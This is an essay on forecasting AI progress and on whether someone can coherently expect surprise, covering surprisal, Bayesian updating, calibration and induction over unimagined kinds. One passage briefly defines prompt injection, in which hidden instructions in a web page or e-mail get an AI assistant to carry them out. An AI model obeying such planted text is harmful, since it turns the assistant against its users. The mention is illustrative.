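# Expecting surprise without forecasting where it will arise

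## What it means to expect a surprise

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) means saying in advance what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects on the world. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some poll researchers, some write a detailed story of the next few years, and others hold tournaments. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers later graded them on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the results. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, opens with the complaint that many papers call AI progress fast, but few people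 say how fast it has been or whether anybody predicted it.

Many people in the field also expect the future to surprise them, whatever their own forecasts say. Suppose a forecaster announces that AI progress will keep surprising us. A colleague asks whether the surprise will come in mathematics, robotics, medicine or the price of computing, and whether it will come next year or in five years. The forecaster doesn't know. Her colleague may well conclude that the claim is empty, because somebody will find whatever happens surprising and she will then say she predicted it. She can reply that if she knew where the surprise was coming from, it would not be a surprise. Neither position is silly, and Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write on the risks of advanced AI, got stuck at about this point in 2021.

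The exchange raises three questions. Can the forecaster hold her attitude without contradicting herself? If she can, what does it commit her to when somebody asks her for numbers about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data? And is it worth publishing a definite forecast that she does not believe, simply to have one to offer? People already publish detailed scenarios without claiming that events will follow them closely. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, defends the practice in an Asterisk interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He calls it a complement to ordinary forecasting, not a substitute, because writing a possibility out in full sometimes shows the writer that it is either more or less plausible than he had expected.

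### Three things people call surprise

Part of the difficulty is that "surprise" has several meanings. Neuroscientists and psychologists have tried hard to define it, but *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions and finds no consensus. Its opening example is a person who opens the curtains on fresh snow after the weather forecast had promised a warm and sunny morning. She may be surprised because what she expected turned out to be wrong, or because she now has to trust the forecast less. The two usually happen together, which is why one word is used for both. But one can happen without the other, and people who talk about AI sometimes mean the first and sometimes the second. They also use the word for a third case that the snow example doesn't cover, in which something happens of a kind nobody had heard of before.

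One kind of surprise is an event that a person had considered and thought improbable. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. Anyone who gave this a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2025 was surprised in this way in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

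Things that fail to arrive can surprise people in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the tournament's participants expected too much of green technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters (people with a proven forecasting record) and $3.50 among specialists in the subject. The actual cost was $7.50. How surprising this was to any one forecaster depends on how wide a range she allowed around her central guess, which can't be determined from the median. Still, someone who says she expects surprises should have disappointments in mind as well as breakthroughs.

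An event can also change a person's beliefs a lot, whether or not she had thought it improbable. For example, OpenAI built GPT-3, the language model it announced in 2020, largely by making its predecessor much bigger, and it was an open question whether making models bigger would keep improving them. Someone who thought the chance was about even had no reason to be astonished when it did, but she had reason to rethink what she expected from the field over the next ten years.

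There are also events that a person has never conceived of. Somebody who listed the computer-security problems of 2025 in 2015 would very likely have left out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an e-mail and an AI assistant that reads the text carries them out. She would not have judged whether this was probable, because she had not imagined assistants that take orders in ordinary prose and read other people's web pages. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) note that the usual contrast between risk, where one can determine numerical probabilities, and uncertainty, where one cannot, leaves out eventualities that nobody imagines before they come to light. In *Why we struggle with our roulette wheel world*, the economist John Kay recalls an underwriter at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, telling him that a Japanese earthquake was no threat to the market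 because "We know that will happen." The underwriter said the threat came from risks that the market's members had never imagined.

In each of these senses, a surprise is a surprise to somebody. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) gives the example of the AIDS virus genome, a string of about 10,000 letters that means a great deal to a biologist and nothing to a layman. The meaning of "AI will keep surprising us" therefore depends on who "us" is. If it means most people, the speaker can have a definite forecast of where the surprises will arise and believe that the public has not caught up. If she includes herself, the puzzle is how she can expect to be surprised without knowing where.

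### The vocabulary of forecasting

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. Baldi appeals to a standard result of Bayesian theory that, given a few reasonable axioms, credences must obey the rules of probability. A forecast is a claim about the future that is definite enough for other people to check later, usually with a credence attached. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% prove true. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, because one 70% forecast that proves false is weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration.

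Surprisal, which Modirshanechi and colleagues also list under the name of Shannon surprise, after the founder of information theory, puts a number on the improbable kind of surprise. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that one had given to what happened:

s = −log₂ p

With a logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. An event at 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event at 25% has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Entropy is the surprisal that a forecaster expects on average, by her own probabilities. To compute it she multiplies the surprisal of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

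H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Expecting a surprise already has one exact meaning in mathematics. Leinster (2017), in *Functional Equations V*, interprets a family of entropies, variations on Shannon's, as "expected surprise".

### A draw with a hundred tickets

In a fair draw from 100 tickets, each ticket has a 1% chance, so whichever one wins, the surprisal is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. That is somewhat more than the surprisal of six heads in a row. Since every possible result has the same surprisal, the entropy is also about 6.6 bits. Anyone who understands the draw is therefore certain that it will produce a result that had only a 1% chance, but can't say which one, because no ticket is more likely to win than any other.

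Suppose her questioner goes through the 100 tickets one at a time and asks whether each will win. Every time, she says "almost certainly not", with a credence of 99%. She knows in advance that one answer will be wrong, but her answers are perfectly calibrated because exactly 99 of the 100 are right. If he asks about ticket 37 alone, she expects hardly any surprise, since the entropy of that yes-or-no question is about 0.08 bits. How much surprisal a person expects depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities. Similarly, someone forecasting AI progress can bet against each specific breakthrough anyone proposes and still expect some breakthrough, without contradicting herself.

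When ticket 37 wins a lottery, the result doesn't count as a success for a forecaster who expects surprises, because it changes nobody's view of the world. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Every throw has a high surprisal, yet people neither find it surprising nor learn anything from it. One proposed repair subtracts the surprisal of the most likely outcome, so that a dart or a ticket scores zero. Wang and colleagues object that this assumes an oracle who knows what the most likely outcome was.

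Baldi changes what he measures instead. His puzzle is "white snow", the random flicker on an untuned television. No programme carries more information in Shannon's sense, and none is more boring. He proposes to look at the viewer's credences in various hypotheses before the event (her prior) and after it (her posterior), and to define surprise as the distance between the two. The usual gauge is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

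D = Σ posterior × log₂ (posterior / prior)

The divergence is zero when beliefs don't change. When snow first interrupts a television programme, the divergence is large because the viewer has to revise her beliefs about what is happening. There may be a storm, a toddler at the controls, or a military coup. A few seconds later she expects snow, and new frames no longer change her beliefs. The divergence then falls to zero, even though the frames continue to add megabytes of information in Shannon's sense.

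The ticket draw had a high surprisal but scores zero by this measure, because the onlooker believed the draw was fair both before and after it. GPT-3 can illustrate the opposite case, in which a result has a low surprisal but changes someone's beliefs considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher in 2019 gave 50% to the hypothesis that bigger models would keep improving and 50% to the hypothesis that they would level off. She thought a result like GPT-3 was 90% likely if the first was true and 10% likely if the second was. Overall she gave the result a 50% chance, so its surprisal was one bit, the same as a coin toss. Yet the result raised her credence in continued improvement from 50% to 90%, a divergence of about 0.53 bits. (Baldi puts the prior and posterior in the opposite order from the formula above, which would give 0.74 bits.)

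Whether the draw supports the forecaster depends on what she meant. If she meant only that each result will be improbable, it does, but the claim is nearly empty, since anyone guessing next year's benchmark scores to two decimal places could say the same. Her listeners probably take her to mean that AI will change her mind about how AI works, and the draw is irrelevant to that claim.

There is even some reason to doubt the stronger claim. Baldi finds that in simple cases, such as a coin of unknown bias, a learner who updates correctly is less surprised, in his sense, by each new observation, and that the surprise shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far. Someone who has watched a fixed process long enough should have mostly stopped changing her mind about it. If AI is still overturning a forecaster's beliefs after ten years, either the process keeps changing or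 she is not updating correctly.

In Modirshanechi and colleagues' framework, the observer assumes that new rules may replace the old ones at any step, with a fixed probability. In one experiment they describe, people watch numbers scattered around a hidden average that occasionally jumps, and the first few numbers after a jump are unexpected. An AI forecaster is in a position more like that of the people in this experiment than that of a ticket-holder.

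Belief change is not a perfect gauge either. Wang and colleagues point out that a learner with a lot of past data becomes slow to change its beliefs. Their example is the physicist Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lives unusually long for its class. One such observation would barely have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifespans, so under Baldi's kind of measure a major discovery would count as an anomaly.

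### What a surprise costs, and what has no price

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who gave 1% to something that then happened scores 0.98 on that question. The logarithmic score is the surprisal of what happened, so the same miss scores 6.6 bits. It has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gave an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

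Under either rule, a forecaster expects her best score when she states her actual credence. The Brier score is still widely used. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, adopted a "Brier Index" as its main measure in March 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes it as the same score on a scale from 0 to 100%, where always forecasting 50% earns 50% and the rankings don't change.

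We can't use either rule to score the remark that AI will keep surprising us, because it includes no event or probability, which is exactly the questioner's complaint. The remark could affect the forecaster's score only if she reflected it in her other forecasts, for instance by giving more probability than her colleagues do to results far from the trend.

Events that nobody had conceived of are harder to deal with. Unawareness means lacking the concept of a possibility, as opposed to believing it improbable. Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. The formula for surprisal requires a probability, and the person who drew up her list in 2015 had not assigned one to prompt injection, not even zero. Baldi's measure requires hypotheses that existed before the event, and none of hers mentioned prompt injection.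 The most she could have done was add a last line, "something not mentioned above", and give it a probability.

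## The case that ordinary probability already allows it

### Many small chances

The draw of a hundred tickets was certain to produce an improbable result. Nothing guarantees one in AI, but many small chances can combine into a large one. Suppose a forecaster follows 20 measured trends in AI, such as the best score on some test or the price of running a model of a given quality. In January she sets a margin around each trend, and she counts the trend as broken if the year's result falls outside it. She gives each trend a 5% chance of breaking. If the trends are independent, the chance that all 20 hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one breaks is about 64%.

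So she expects each trend to hold and at least one of them to break. She can't tell a colleague which one will break, but he can still test her claim. By her numbers, one trend breaks per year on average, and the chance of five years without a break is only 0.6%. If five such years go by, he has good grounds for saying she was wrong.

The 64% figure assumes the trends are independent, but AI trends aren't, since many depend on the same spending on chips. The chance of at least one break would be 5% if the 20 trends could only break together, and 100% if no two could break in the same year. Suppose half of each trend's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a 2.5% chance of an investment slump that breaks all 20 at once, and the other half is independent of the other trends. The chance of at least one break is then about 42%. The average number of breaks is one in all three cases.

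In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a similar situation, now called the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in her book, since she would have removed any she doubted. Yet she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, because readers found some in her earlier books. Her beliefs can't all be true, but she seems reasonable. The conflict disappears if we describe her beliefs as credences. If she is 99% sure of each of 100 independent claims, she should be 37% sure that they are all true and 63% sure that at least one is false. She can't say which, or she would have corrected it. A forecaster who expects a surprise is in the same position when she says she can't tell where it will arise, since otherwise it wouldn't be a surprise.

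These are fairly mild surprises, in the sense of being improbable. A break with a 5% probability has a surprisal of about 4.3 bits, less than that of a given ticket winning a hundred-ticket draw. Whether the break also changes her mind about AI depends on which trend broke and why.

### The surprise examination

Another old puzzle seems to show that nobody can sensibly expect a surprise. A teacher tells her class that she will give an exam one morning next week, Monday to Friday, and that they won't expect it. A student reasons that it can't be on Friday, because by then Friday would be the only day left and everybody would expect it. That makes Thursday the last possible day, so the same reasoning rules out Thursday, and so on back to Monday. She concludes that there can be no surprise exam. The teacher gives one on Wednesday, and the student is surprised.

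Philosophers disagree about exactly where she goes wrong, but we can work out what she can coherently expect. Suppose she thinks the five days equally likely. On Monday morning her credence that the exam will be that day is 1/5. If Monday passes without an exam, four days remain, so her credence on Tuesday is 1/4. It then rises to 1/3 on Wednesday, 1/2 on Thursday and 1 on Friday. Let's say the exam surprises her if her credence that morning was below one half. Only an exam on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday would then surprise her, so the weekend before, she should be 60% confident of a surprise.

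She can be more confident of a surprise if she expects the exam early. If her credence in an exam that day is just under one half each morning from Monday to Thursday, the chance of reaching Friday without an exam is just over 1/16, so she is almost 94% confident of a surprise. She can be certain that any exam will surprise her only if she allows that there may not be one, because otherwise her credence will reach 1 on the morning of the last day she thinks possible. For example, if she gives each of the five days a 1/7 chance and no exam a 2/7 chance, her morning credences rise from 1/7 on Monday to 1/3 on Friday, all below one half. But she is then only 71% confident that there will be an exam.

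An AI forecaster faces the same problem as the student in the surprise exam paradox if she is certain that a breakthrough will come before the end of 2030 and certain that it will surprise her. If it had not happened by the last day of 2030, she would have to expect it that day, so it could not surprise her. She can still coherently expect a surprise if she considers both claims very likely rather than certain, or if she drops the deadline.

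### Why she can't expect her credence to rise on average

The student's credence that the exam will be on Friday starts at 1/5. There is a 4/5 chance that the exam isn't on Monday, in which case her credence rises to 1/4, and a 1/5 chance that it is, in which case her credence falls to zero. A rise is likely, but the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is still 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5.

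This holds for any claim H and any piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up. H can be true along with E or true without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

and by the definition of conditional probability

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is her current credence. The right side is the average of the two credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Yudkowsky named this result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry of the same title rearranges the formula to show that the change she would make on seeing E, multiplied by the chance of E, is equal and opposite to the change she would make on not seeing E, multiplied by the chance of not seeing it. So if her credence is likely to shift slightly in one direction, there must be a small chance that it will shift a lot in the other.

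Yudkowsky takes his example of breaking the rule from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took fear in prison as proof of guilt, and it took a lack of fear as proof too, on the grounds that witches put on a bold front. By the same rule, someone who thinks AI is a surprising field can count a sudden breakthrough and a sudden stall as evidence for that view only if a year in which everything stays on trend counts against it.

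In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about how a person should regard her own later opinions, which he called reflection. On the supposition that her credence in a claim A will be r tomorrow, her credence in A today should be r as well:

P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = r) = r

If she averages this over all the values r might take, her credence today equals the average credence she expects to have tomorrow. Someone who gives 30% to a milestone by 2035, but expects to be at 40% on average after seeing next year's models, should say 40% now. Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem about what a person would believe if she took in the evidence correctly, while Reflection also requires her to trust that she will take it in correctly.

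### Carlsmith on becoming more worried about AI

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) applied these rules to a pattern he had seen in others and in himself. A company releases a new model, people try it, and many of them become more worried about an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). That makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but if it is about as good as they expected, they should have been that worried already.

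He accepts that a person can sometimes predict which way her credence will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it falls to zero balances the likely small rise. His AI example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence in catastrophe now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. It has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32.

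According to Carlsmith, people go wrong because they can't feel the force of a future model from a distance. Asked in advance, the same person might guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would put her at only 20%, which makes her overall credence 18%. Then the model arrives and she finds herself at 50%. Somebody could in principle make money from her. She would have agreed beforehand to sell, for $30 if GPT-6 turned out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe, because she thought it would be worth $20 to her by then. On the day it is worth $50 to her. (How anybody would collect on this particular bet is another matter, as Carlsmith grants.)

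He thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then at 65%. These numbers implied that, if such systems were built, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he thought about it, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe.

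By his own 2021 numbers, he should have given that doubling less than an even chance. If someone at 5% had a better than even chance of reaching 10%, her average future credence would be above 5% even if it fell to zero in every other case. In general, the chance that a credence will ever grow x-fold is at most 1/x. This limit matters most for people with extreme views. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance should be at least 90% sure that she will never reach 10%. The same limit applies to someone nearly certain of catastrophe, for her credence that it will be avoided.

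But some people can reasonably expect to become more worried. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will tell her so. If there is, she thinks it 10% likely to be big enough to kill her, so her credence in dying is 8%. She has an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise that credence to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably be harmless if it does, should become more worried as its arrival becomes more certain. But the woman's credence rises by only two percentage points. If it jumps to 50% when she sees no sign, either she has learned something else or 8% was never her real credence.

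Carlsmith also describes a surprise that should not change anyone's credences. In 2023 he read a paper in which 25 artificial agents in a small simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier, he would have given a very high probability to seeing such a paper someday. A forecaster who says that AI will keep surprising her may be predicting this kind of feeling. If so, her remark is compatible with any forecast, and she should check whether her probabilities already reflect what she expects to feel.

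He is wary of applying the arithmetic too strictly. If you press someone for the probability that the next president will be a potato, she may say one in 10^50 and, a moment later, one in 10^40. By the 1/x rule, she should have given that change less than a one-in-a-billion chance, but it would be silly to hold her to this, since she hadn't thought carefully about either number. He also thinks that someone whose estimate was far too low should admit the mistake and move straight to a better one, rather than creep upwards for the sake of consistency.

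### How much she can expect to change her mind

A forecaster can calculate how much she should expect her credence to move, even though she can't expect it to move in a particular direction on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a credence and adding the results. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If she starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, she should expect a total movement of 0.25.

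The expected sum of the squared changes in her credence is the same whether she learns the answer all at once or in steps. If she learns it all at once, her credence changes by 0.5, and the square is 0.25. If she first gets a hint that takes her to 75% or 25%, that step adds 0.0625. From 75%, there is a 3/4 chance that she goes up to 100%, which adds another 0.0625, and a 1/4 chance that she drops to zero, which adds 0.5625. The second step therefore adds 0.1875 on average, and the same is true from 25%, so the expected total is again 0.25.

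The proof is short. If her credence goes from p to q in one step, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The equality also holds for other measures. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin show that it holds when movement is the relative entropy between new and old beliefs and uncertainty is Shannon entropy. Under these measures, a forecaster who starts at 50% and will learn the answer expects exactly one bit of belief change in total. Surprisal and belief change, which differed in the ticket draw and the GPT-3 example, are equal on average when the beliefs are about the question that gets settled.

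Our forecaster can therefore expect to change her mind a lot only if she is uncertain now. At 98%, she can expect a total movement of only 0.0196 on that question. If she says that AI will probably overturn her opinion several times before the answer is known, she shouldn't be at 98%.

This also gives outsiders a way to check her without knowing what she ought to believe. A single history is weak evidence. The 2019 draft proves that someone who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, and it would take 68 swings between 40% and 60% to get there. The limits can be tighter for a specific pattern: a reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a credence has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. The test is much stronger with many histories. The draft applies it to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave and revised probabilities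 for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their credences moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. In sports betting on the exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal once very rapid price changes that looked like trading noise were removed.

Forecasters who change their beliefs too much on average can still change them too little in response to important evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they change their minds too much over the weekly news and too little over the occasional result that should make them start again.

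The test doesn't work on forecasts that give only an expected value. Someone might report only her mean estimate of the year a milestone will arrive, and move it back and forth by a decade every few months. Augenblick and Rabin show that correct updating could produce any such sequence if the range of possible years was wide enough. To let others check her updating, she also has to publish the variance of her forecast, because the expected squared movement of her estimate should equal the expected fall in that variance.

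### Intervals that she expects to miss

A forecaster can't coherently expect more surprisal than the entropy of her own probabilities. If she expects more, her stated probabilities are not her credences.

Forecasters most often run into this with intervals. Suppose a forecaster gives a range for each of ten quantities and says she is 90% sure that each result will fall inside its range. She should expect one result in ten to fall outside. If the quantities are independent, the chance of three or more falling outside is about 7%. But if she adds that AI is full of surprises and that she expects three in ten to fall outside, she contradicts herself, because she is treating her ranges as 70% intervals while calling them 90% intervals.

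The mistake would worsen her logarithmic score. A 90% credence that a result will fall inside the interval has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the average penalty she expects per question. If the true figure is 70%, she will average 1.10 bits by saying 90% and 0.88 by saying 70%. To keep offering 90% intervals, she must widen them. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval that catches 70% of results has to become about 1.6 times as wide to catch 90%.

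She can do all this without knowing which of the ten results will be odd, or whether they will be too high or too low. If she thought most would be too high, though, she would have to raise the intervals as well as widen them. Wider intervals are the most practical thing ordinary probability offers someone who expects surprises. If she says she expects them but her intervals are no wider, her colleague is right to ignore her.

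### Whether she can doubt her own calibration

All of this assumes that the forecaster can trust her present and future credences, and often she has reason not to. Someone who had soup for dinner and expects to have forgotten it by next year should not become less sure of it tonight. In Carlsmith's example, a person with a phobia of flying knows that once she is on the plane she will think a crash much more likely, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now. So reflection fails when a person expects to lose information or react to it badly. Carlsmith is reluctant to attribute every expected change of mind about AI to future bias, though that would be convenient, because his future self will have seen much more of it. He adds that he must also trust his later self if that self sees the technology and feels relieved.

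A stranger difficulty concerns present credences. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster gives probability 1 to his own long-run calibration. Dawid imagines a weather forecaster who each day gives a probability for the next day's rain, knowing how all his earlier forecasts turned out. Suppose we select days by any rule that uses only what he knew the day before, such as "days on which he said about 30%". If the selected set keeps growing forever, he must be certain that the proportion of rainy days in it will converge on his average forecast for those days.

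Dawid thought this destructive, though it sounds like good news. Suppose the forecaster also states a median for each day's maximum temperature, a figure he thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or not. Over many days, 80% of the temperatures exceed his medians. Any sensible person would conclude that he guesses too low. But a coherent forecaster has already used all the earlier results in setting each new median, so by his own probabilities the days are like independent tosses of a fair coin. He must therefore attribute the 80% to extraordinary luck. He also can't correct his forecasts using his record, because he would then be giving two probabilities to one event on the same information. Yet, as Dawid says, real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, and no realistic one would be so sure of himself.

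This applies to an ideal forecaster who has allowed from the start for every way of being wrong, including his own bad habits, so it need not rule out the advice to widen one's intervals. A real forecaster who finds that only 70% of results fall inside her 90% intervals has learned that she didn't allow for all of them. When she widens her intervals she is correcting faulty probabilities, and it is no great objection that those probabilities made no allowance for the correction. Dawid himself accepts that an apparent failure of calibration discredits the whole of a statistical model that a forecaster has adopted.

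No set of probabilities would spare her the trouble, because Oakes (1985) proved that no prior is calibrated for every possible sequence of events. For example, if it rained whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, any forecaster who issued definite probabilities would remain badly calibrated forever.

In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that this kind of certainty is arrogant. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, explains the argument with an endless stream of 0s and 1s. An observer has to judge whether the stream is periodic, meaning that it repeats some block of digits for ever. She succeeds if her credence that it is periodic eventually settles on the correct side of one half. She is open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some continuation would take her credence above one half and another would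 take it below. Belot proved that an open-minded observer succeeds only on a "meagre" set of streams, which is very small in a technical sense, even though her own credences make her certain that she will succeed.

Whether this is arrogant depends on how one measures the size of a set of streams. A meagre set can still be probable. If you toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads will approach one half with probability 1, although the sequences for which this happens form a meagre set. An observer with good reason to think that a coin produces the digits can therefore ignore the charge of arrogance. The charge has more force against someone who has no idea where the digits come from but is certain of getting the answer. Weatherson thinks it succeeds against anyone with a single precise probability for everything, and he proposes to represent a person by a set of probability functions instead.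 He compares the set to a parliament, whose members can reasonably have powers together that none of them should have alone. The argument isn't settled. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart (2019) say that one rebuttal of Belot relies on conditions stronger than his own, and that a more compelling version of his argument exists.

Dawid's and Belot's results both concern endless sequences, which no AI forecaster has. Over a finite run, a forecaster can be as modest as she likes. In Weatherson's example, an observer will see the first digit of a three-digit stream. She wants to know whether the stream will contain more 1s than 0s, and thinks all eight possible streams are equally likely. She knows beforehand that, after seeing one digit, she has a 75% chance of leaning towards the right answer.

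Dawid's forecaster also learns each result before he makes the next forecast. Somebody who publishes a hundred forecasts for 2035 today learns none of the results for years. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a coherent person who gets no feedback and treats the events as interchangeable expects to be well calibrated only if she also regards them as independent. She may have good reason not to. Harrison argued in 1977 that even the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury are related for a person guessing both, because the same person is making the guesses.

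AI forecasts are related in more obvious ways. Suppose a forecaster lists 100 milestones for 2035. She is 80% confident that heavy investment in AI will continue, in which case each milestone has an 80% chance, independently of the others. If investment collapses, each has a 30% chance. She therefore gives every milestone 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, or 70%. But she expects about 80 milestones to happen if investment continues and about 30 if it collapses, so the total will almost certainly not be close to 70. Her forecasts are coherent, yet she expects her record on this list to look miscalibrated. She can't improve it by changing any of the forecasts, because she doesn't know whether the investment will continue.

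## The case that unimagined events can be given a probability

A forecaster who adds up many small chances needs a list of things that might happen, but some surprises aren't on anybody's list, as prompt injection wasn't in 2015. Can she still give a probability to the events missing from hers?

### What Popper's argument rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a well-known reason to think that unimagined events can't be given a probability. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he argued against doctrines, such as Marxism, that claim to foresee the course of history. He said that the growth of knowledge influences history, and that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict history. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason for the second premise, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know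 only tomorrow." An essay on Mises Wire presents predicting future knowledge as a contradiction, because anyone who could predict a piece of it would have it now, so it would not be future knowledge.

For example, someone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it worked would already have made much of the discovery. Similarly, an AI forecaster who could describe the idea that today's systems lack could build a system that used it.

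I think the argument succeeds only against forecasts of what a discovery will contain. People who don't have a proof of a conjecture can still predict that mathematicians will settle it. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave dates for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad without knowing how to build the system that would win it. The argument also doesn't rule out forecasts of how often discoveries arrive. A journal editor can estimate quite well how many papers she will receive next year, even though she can't say what they will show.

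An editor knows what a paper is, though. Someone forecasting the rate of events that nobody has imagined has to count them without being able to name them.

### Crows, pandas and black balls

Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, treats giving unimagined events a probability as a problem of induction, or reasoning from past cases to new ones. In his example, an observer in new terrain expects to see black crows and comes across a giant panda. The sighting is evidence about how likely she is to meet other new species, even though she had no belief about pandas for it to confirm or upset and may seem to have to start from scratch. She should expect more new species if nearly every animal she meets belongs to one, but not if she keeps meeting the same few.

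Statisticians call this the sampling-of-species problem. Laplace had a rule for the easier case where she knows all the possible kinds in advance. If there are t kinds, and n_j of her first n observations were of kind j, the chance that the next one is also of kind j is

(n_j + 1) / (n + t)

In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan allowed for a kind that wasn't on the list by adding one to the denominator:

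(n_j + 1) / (n + t + 1)

These chances no longer add up to 1. The remainder, 1/(n + t + 1), is the chance that the next observation is of a new kind.

De Morgan didn't justify the rule, and it wasn't obvious that it was consistent. Zabell shows that the rule is consistent by describing an urn that produces exactly these chances. The urn starts with one black ball and one ball of each of t colours. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. If it was coloured, she adds another ball of the same colour. If it was black, she adds a ball of a new colour. Since there is only ever one black ball, new colours appear less often as the urn fills.

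We can also give the black ball a weight θ (theta) other than 1, so that novelty is more or less likely. If the urn starts with nothing but the black ball, the chance that the next draw brings a new colour is

θ / (θ + n)

and the chance of a colour already drawn n_j times is n_j/(θ + n). This is the Ewens form of the rule, after the geneticist Warren Ewens, who in 1972 found the associated formula while studying how genetic variants arise. With θ = 1 it is De Morgan's rule for someone who starts with no list at all.

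Another derivation of this formula shows how a person can expect novelty without expecting any particular novelty. It starts with a long list of t kinds and a more general version of Laplace's rule, in which kind j has probability (n_j + a)/(n + ta) for some small number a. If she has seen k kinds so far, the t − k unseen kinds have a combined probability of (t − k)a/(n + ta). As t grows without limit and a shrinks so that ta approaches θ, the probability of any given unseen kind goes to zero, but the combined probability of all the unseen kinds goes to θ/(θ + n).

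### What the rule takes for granted

All of this depends on a symmetry assumption. If a person knows the possible outcomes, she may regard a series of observations as exchangeable, meaning that she thinks any reordering of the series is as probable as the original. Before she knows that pandas exist, she can't have a credence in "crow, panda, crow", but she can have one in "something, then something else, then the first thing again". Zabell therefore drops the names and keeps only the pattern of repeats. Her beliefs are exchangeable in this new sense if the probability she gives a pattern depends only on how many kinds turned up once, how many turned up twice, and so on.

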